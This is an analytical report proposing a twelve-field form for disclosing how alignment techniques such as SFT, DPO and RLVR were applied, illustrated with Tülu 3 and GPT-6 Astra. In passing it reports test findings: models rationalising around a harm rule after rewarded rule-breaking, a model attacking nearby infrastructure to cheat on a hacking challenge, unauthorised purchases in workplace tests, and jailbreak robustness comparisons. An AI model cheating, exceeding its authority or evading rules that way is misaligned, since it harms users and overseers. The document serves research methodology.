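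The models did learn the reasons. When asked why it had chosen an American company, the model with the value-based constitution mentioned benefits to America, while the model whose rules rested on the constitution's authority cited the constitution. Yet after the training that rewarded rule-breaking, the models argued their way around the rule against harm about equally often. Explanations reduced similar behaviour in *Model Spec Midtraining*, so the choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain why the results differ. A larger difference is that *Model Spec Midtraining* used fixed tests, whereas here the models had just been rewarded for breaking the rule. Strong rewards could overwhelm a modest benefit from explanations.

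That would not explain why Khursheed and colleagues also saw little difference before they applied the opposing rewards. Their reinforcement learning with a constitution judge may have reduced the difference, because the judge rewarded much the same conduct under all three constitutions. They also trained only one model per constitution, so they could easily have missed a small benefit.

The wording of a constitution may matter less than the amount of training and the choice of model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained Gemma and Qwen models to behave cautiously without a constitution in the prompt. All of them followed the constitution easily when it was in the prompt, but the Gemma models picked up the character from training much more readily than the Qwen models did. The amount of training had more effect than most details of the constitution, although declarative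 phrasing helped.

The evidence is strongest for including reasons in the example answers, where the misalignment rate fell from 15% to about 3% with a similar amount of data. One study found that including reasons in the constitution itself helped, while another found almost no benefit. Training the same model on each study's explanations, with several runs of each, would show whether the results differed because of what the explanations said.

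## What a report of an alignment technique should state

Readers could settle some disputes about sycophancy, backdoors and constitutional training more easily if every study reported the same basic facts about its procedure. A form with twelve fields covers most of what they need. A developer can fill it in for its own model, and a reader can fill it in from published documents to see what is missing.

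### A form with twelve fields

| Field | What to state | Wrong conclusion it helps prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | Its exact name and earlier training | The technique taught a skill that the model already had |
| Stages in order | Every stage up to the tested checkpoint | Preference training caused a change that happened during SFT |
| Data | Amount, source, and who or what wrote the prompts and responses | People's preferences caused a habit that came from another model |
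| Judges | Who or what judged the responses, and by what instructions | Two sets of preference pairs are interchangeable |
| Objective and settings | Loss or reward, β, learning rate and code version | An algorithm does harm, when one setting was poor |
| Amount of training | Examples, passes through the data and updates | A method fails, when the run was too short or too long |
| Comparison model | Its exact name and every known difference | One change caused the combined effect of several |
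| Outcome measure | The test, its version, and how closely it resembles the training data | Practice on similar questions is general improvement |
| Runs and selection | Number of seeds, and how the team chose the run it reports | A lucky run is a real effect |
| Ablations | Which parts the team removed or replaced, and the results | Every part of the procedure helped |
| Missing information | What the developer withholds or doesn't know | A step that nobody mentions didn't happen |
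| Scope of the claim | The models, behaviours and conditions tested | The result holds for everything with the same label |

Each entry should be specific enough that it would be false of many other models. "Trained with human feedback" describes hundreds of models, so a better entry would be "crowd workers chose the less harmful of two responses from the SFT checkpoint," which describes few. If the answer is unknown or secret, the form should say so, because readers tend to guess when information is missing, as many did with text-davinci-002. The completed form also gives reviewers most of the information they need to answer the four questions to ask before pooling results.

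### The form filled in for Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a good test of the form because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI released the weights, data and code. The paper, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), describes the recipe in detail. These are the entries for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Field | Tülu 3 8B |
| --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | Llama 3.1 8B, base version |
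| Stages in order | SFT, length-normalised DPO, then RLVR with PPO |
| Data | 939,344 SFT prompts, with responses by people, GPT-4o and other models; 271,409 preference pairs; about 30,000 RLVR prompts |
| Judges | GPT-4o for most preference pairs; a program for RLVR |
| Objective and settings | DPO with β = 5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷; RLVR with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and β = 0.05 |
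| Amount of training | Two passes through the SFT data, one through the preference pairs, and an RLVR run from which the team took an early checkpoint |
| Comparison model | Its own SFT and DPO checkpoints, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Outcome measure | 12 benchmarks used during development and 7 held back |
| Runs and selection | Best of five SFT seeds; RLVR checkpoint with the best results on mathematics and instruction following |
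| Ablations | Data sources, AI judges, algorithms and settings |
| Missing information | Llama 3.1's pretraining data and GPT-4o's training, which Meta and OpenAI have not released |
| Scope of the claim | This recipe on Llama 3.1 8B, for the skills tested |

Several entries, including the starting checkpoint, would mislead a reader if they were any shorter. A figure for how well a dataset teaches mathematics means little without the name of the base model. After training on the same SFT data, Llama 3.1 8B solved 31.5% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 49.4% and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B solved 56.4%.

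A report that names GPT-4o as the judge of its preference pairs should also state how the researchers turned GPT-4o's ratings into pairs. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They averaged the four ratings, took the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The researchers, not GPT-4o, decided that the four qualities should count equally, so a response rated 5 for helpfulness and instruction following but 1 for honesty and truthfulness tied with a response rated 3 for everything.

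A GPT model rated all but about 7% of Tülu 3's preference pairs. For each of the other 19,890 pairs, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and the response to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response to the original.

The value of β is misleading without the exact loss. Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For two responses of 200 tokens, β = 5 in the length-normalised version has the same effect as β = 5/200 = 0.025 in ordinary DPO. Someone who read only "DPO, β = 5" would expect the model to have stayed very close to the reference model, but this setting lets it move much further.

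Early experiments with the public UltraFeedback preference data show how much the settings matter. These are some of the averages across the development benchmarks. All three length-normalised runs shown here used the same learning rate.

| Method | β | Passes through the data | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | – | – | 55.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
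| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

A team that tried only β = 2 would have reported that length-normalised DPO badly damages a model. With β = 5, training for one pass instead of three raised the average by 3.9 points. The researchers also tried six settings for the winning method and only one for ordinary DPO, so the winning method had more chances to score well.

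A report should state the code version along with the settings, because two teams could use the same data and learning rate and still run different procedures. Lambert and colleagues noticed that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave worse models in their own software than in another setup, and traced most of the gap to how a common library averaged the loss. When the library processed a batch in pieces, it could weight each response equally instead of each token. A token in a 10-token response would then count 100 times as much as a token in a 1,000-token response.

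The field for comparison models would record that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 differ in preference data as well as size. The larger model's data included 82,783 pairs that the smaller one's lacked, and left out the 19,890 pairs built from relaxed prompts. Size alone may therefore not explain any difference in their behavior.

The outcome measure has to be specific too. The safety score is an average over six tests, and higher is better throughout this table.

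| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 8B, Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| 8B, XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| 70B, average of six tests | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B, average of six tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO lowered Tülu 3's average safety score at all three model sizes. The 8B model's score fell most on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. Its score rose slightly on XSTest, which checks that a model answers harmless requests as well as refusing dangerous ones. Saying that DPO made Tülu 3 less safe is therefore a fair summary of the average, but it is wrong for the 8B model's XSTest result.

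Even the version of a benchmark can matter. The finished 8B model averages 65.1 in one table and 64.8 in another, because its score on a set of reasoning problems differs by 3 points. The DPO checkpoint's average differs in the same way, at 64.7 and 64.4. RLVR added 0.4 points in either table, but a reader who took one figure from each could calculate an improvement of 0.1 or 0.7.

An improvement of 0.4 is also about as large as the spread across the five SFT seeds for the 8B model, whose averages ran from 59.8 to 60.1. For the 70B model, three seeds gave 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the team continued with the best. DPO then added 3.6 points, slightly more than the 2.6-point spread across those seeds.

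The ablations show which results depended on the safety data. When Lambert and colleagues removed it from SFT, the 8B model's safety score fell by about 18 points, from 93.1 to a still fairly good 74.7, and most of its other scores barely changed.

### The form filled in for GPT-6 Astra

The same exercise is much harder for a closed model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes what was then the company's most capable broadly released model. The entry below for the starting checkpoint comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for the EU. The other entries come from the system card's sections on training data, robustness, restrictions and workplace behaviour.

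| Field | What OpenAI discloses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model | Filled |
| Stages in order | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, and post-training for users under 18; no complete list or order | Partly filled |
| Data | "Diverse datasets", examples of how to apply OpenAI's written principles, and attacks generated by other models | Partly filled |
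| Judges | Nothing on who or what graded the training | Empty |
| Objective and settings | Penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions; no algorithm or settings | Partly filled |
| Amount of training | Nothing for post-training | Empty |
| Comparison model | Mainly GPT-5.6 Sol | Filled |
| Outcome measure | Many tests, often with notes on how they relate to training | Filled |
| Runs and selection | Nothing on repeated training runs | Empty |
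| Ablations | None for training; one for instructions given during use | Empty for training |
| Missing information | No list of what OpenAI withholds | Empty |
| Scope of the claim | Warnings that the tests may not predict behaviour elsewhere | Filled |

Most of the testing fields are filled in, but few of the training fields are, so a reader can learn a lot about how Astra behaves but very little about why it behaves that way.

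In one test, the model faces an extremely difficult hacking challenge and could cheat by attacking nearby infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI states that it built no training environments to match this test but did penalise cheating in other tasks. This statement is useful because it makes it unlikely that Astra improved through practice on the test. It does not show that the penalties caused the improvement, since Astra is a new model rather than a further-trained Sol, and OpenAI also changed the mix of its pretraining data to improve alignment.

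Another problem with the jailbreak comparison is that OpenAI used attacks that other models had designed to work against earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the earlier models' lower scores unsurprising. Half of the attacks came from a model that had generated none of Astra's training data, so Astra's high score on these is better evidence that its robustness generalises. But even these attacks don't allow a neutral comparison between Astra and the earlier models they targeted.

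The one ablation removes a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. Without the policy, Sol caused a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of the workplace tests, compared with 3.4% for Astra. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra's advantage was therefore 15.4 percentage points without the policy and 5.0 with it. The smaller figure is closer to what users would notice, because the policy is on by default.

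Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, has a similar gap. Its account of the training process describes post-training in one sentence, as work to align the model with the values in Claude's constitution. The card adds that crowd workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but the introduction does not describe their instructions or how their choices are used in training. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the training data and methods of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, as undisclosed, even though it also had a lengthy system card.

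Anthropic discloses that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. Without that fact, a reader who saw Fable block a biology question that Mythos answers could wrongly attribute the difference to training.

### What existing checklists cover

Medical researchers had the same problem with treatments such as exercise and counselling. Hoffmann, Erueti and Glasziou (2013), in *Poor description of non-pharmacological interventions*, examined 137 treatments from published trials and judged that only 39% were adequately described. When they wrote to the trials' authors for the missing details, this rose to 59%, so some authors had known the details and left them out.

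In 2014, Hoffmann and colleagues published TIDieR, a 12-item checklist for describing a treatment. The items include who provided the treatment, what materials they used, how often they gave it, and how closely they followed the plan. The items on providers and dose correspond to the fields for judges and amount of training. The item on the plan is worth copying, because a training run often doesn't end as the team intended.

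The best-known checklists in machine learning have other purposes. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 mainly to describe a finished model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. REFORMS, by Kapoor and colleagues, has 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. It thoroughly covers errors such as leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training data, but it was not designed to describe how someone trained an assistant.

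*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) comes closer. It proposes that developers disclose how they select and train human judges, how they choose the examples to judge, and how the reward model handles disagreement. These disclosures would improve the entry for judges in almost any report, but they best fit RLHF in the strict sense. A developer that used DPO with an AI judge could truthfully mark several of them "not applicable".

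### A taxonomy with six dimensions

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways to change a trained model along six dimensions: what changes in the system (mechanism), why someone changes it (goal), what data the change requires, how long it lasts, how much of the model it affects (scope), and what kind of model it applies to. The techniques in the table below all permanently change a language model's parameters, so they differ in only three of these dimensions.

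| Technique | Goal | Data | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | Specialisation, alignment, safety | Instructions with responses | Part or all of the model |
| RLHF | Alignment, safety | Preference pairs | Part or all of the model, plus a surrogate model |
| DPO | Alignment, safety | Preference pairs | Part or all of the model |
| RLAIF and Constitutional AI | Alignment, safety | Data derived from a constitution | Part or all of the model |
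| RLVR | Reasoning | Tasks with checkable answers | Part or all of the model |

RLHF and DPO have the same coordinates except that RLHF involves a surrogate model (the reward model), which is a fair summary of one structural difference. But two versions of RLHF with different judges, values of β and starting checkpoints would have identical coordinates, even if one made a model more sycophantic and the other made it less so.

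Afdideh and colleagues deliberately leave loss functions, reward design and limits on optimisation out of the mechanism dimension, because they all produce the same kind of change to the model's parameters. They recommend documenting the training protocol separately, and the twelve fields could serve as that document. The taxonomy also has no dimension for the order of stages.

Real procedures don't always match the standard coordinates. The taxonomy defines preference pairs as responses ranked by people, but GPT-4o rated the responses in most of Tülu 3's pairs. It lists reasoning as the goal of RLVR, but half of Tülu 3's RLVR prompts train the model to follow precise instructions, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. Afdideh and colleagues allow for this by advising developers to replace the standard profile with the details of their own procedure.

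The taxonomy is most useful for identifying what kind of change someone has made to a deployed system. A regulator may need to know whether a company retrained the model, added a removable component or only edited the prompt, and the taxonomy's coordinates clearly distinguish these changes.

### What the law and transparency indices require

Developers have to tell regulators more about training than they have to tell the public. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document its training methods, its main design choices and what it designed the model to optimise. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models includes a standard form for recording this information. Providers give the entries on training methods to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but do not have to publish them.

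Providers have to publish a summary of the content they trained on. OpenAI's summary for Astra, for example, shows whether Astra was built from an earlier model. But such a summary mainly covers where the data came from, so it can be complete without describing a reward or a judge.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and catastrophic risk assessments. As enacted, the law does not require developers to list post-training stages. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU code.

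The voluntary Foundation Model Transparency Index covers training stages more directly, but developers can name and divide those stages differently, which can make their descriptions hard to compare.

Regulators also have to decide when further training turns one model into another. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the AI Act can treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as a provider, but it does not define fine-tuning technically. European Commission guidelines use a threshold of one third of the original training compute. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's argument that this threshold could miss techniques that use little compute but have large effects on behaviour.

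Post-training Tülu 3 8B took 792 GPU-hours, of which SFT took 192, DPO 80 and the full RLVR run 520. This training used far less than a third of the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B, but it turned a text predictor into an assistant that refuses most harmful requests.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Developers have good reason to withhold a data mixture that took months to find, because rivals could copy it. That reason applies much less to the number of training runs or to whether the judges were people. A company could publish the type of judge and the order of stages, and show auditors under a confidentiality agreement the judge's full instructions, samples of the data and the failed runs. The auditors could then publish answers to narrow questions, such as whether the training data contained scenarios like those in the safety tests.

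Anthropic already lets external evaluators test a version of a model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. If the versions otherwise match, comparing them isolates the effect of that training far better than comparing two public releases, and the evaluator does not need to see the training recipe.

Disclosure could also help people misuse a model. A collection of successful attacks from robustness training would help an attacker, as would the exact point at which a model starts to refuse. Developers should keep that material private, but they can still report what readers need to know about it. For example, OpenAI reported that half of its jailbreak prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, without publishing the prompts.

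Writing down the settings takes little time for a team that keeps records, but repeating the training can take a lot of compute. One SFT run took about 192 GPU-hours for Tülu 3 8B and 3,200 for the 70B version, and the final reinforcement learning run for the 405B version took nearly 12,000. A developer shouldn't have to train its largest model five times, so a report can state "one run" if its claim takes that into account.

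Some evidence supports the worry that people will fill in a checklist by rote. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify changes to their models in advance. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that submissions often lacked the technical details needed to judge the models' reliability. Reviewers can help by asking for a rewrite of any entry that would be equally true of a competitor's model, such as the statement that Astra trained on "diverse datasets".

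Even a full record may not explain what caused a behaviour. Olmo 3's preference data was public, but the cause of one behaviour stayed unexplained until researchers altered the data and trained new models. Researchers still need experiments like these, and detailed reporting helps them decide which to run.

### Wording claims and citations

Even a complete form won't help someone who reads only the headline, so the headline should name the model and, where the evidence supports it, the procedure. The abstract should add the baseline and the size of the effect. Anyone citing the result should keep those details and any limits the original researchers stated.

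| Where the claim appears | Misleading | Better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline about a technique | Preference training makes AI less safe | DPO lowered Tülu 3's average safety score at three model sizes |
| Abstract | RLVR improves mathematical ability | RLVR raised Tülu 3 8B's score on grade-school problems from 84.3% to 87.6%, but left the 70B model at 93.5% |
| Headline about a new release | Robustness training protects GPT-6 Astra from jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra refuses more adversarial prompts than earlier GPT models |
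| Citation of a comparison | Lambert and colleagues showed that DPO is better than PPO | With an untuned reward model, PPO scored slightly below DPO in one comparison by Lambert and colleagues |
| Citation of a product's behaviour | Fable 5.1's safety training makes it more cautious than Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights |

Claims that a technique fails need the same care. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that their findings provide evidence that "RLHF fails to capture the true complexity of user intent". Their data are 1,500 short descriptions of how people would like an AI model to behave. The disagreements among these descriptions are a good reason to doubt that one reward model could satisfy everyone, but the researchers did not train a model or compare one before and after RLHF. The evidence supports a narrower claim, such as "Survey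 respondents disagreed about what truthfulness means, so a single reward model may not represent them all."
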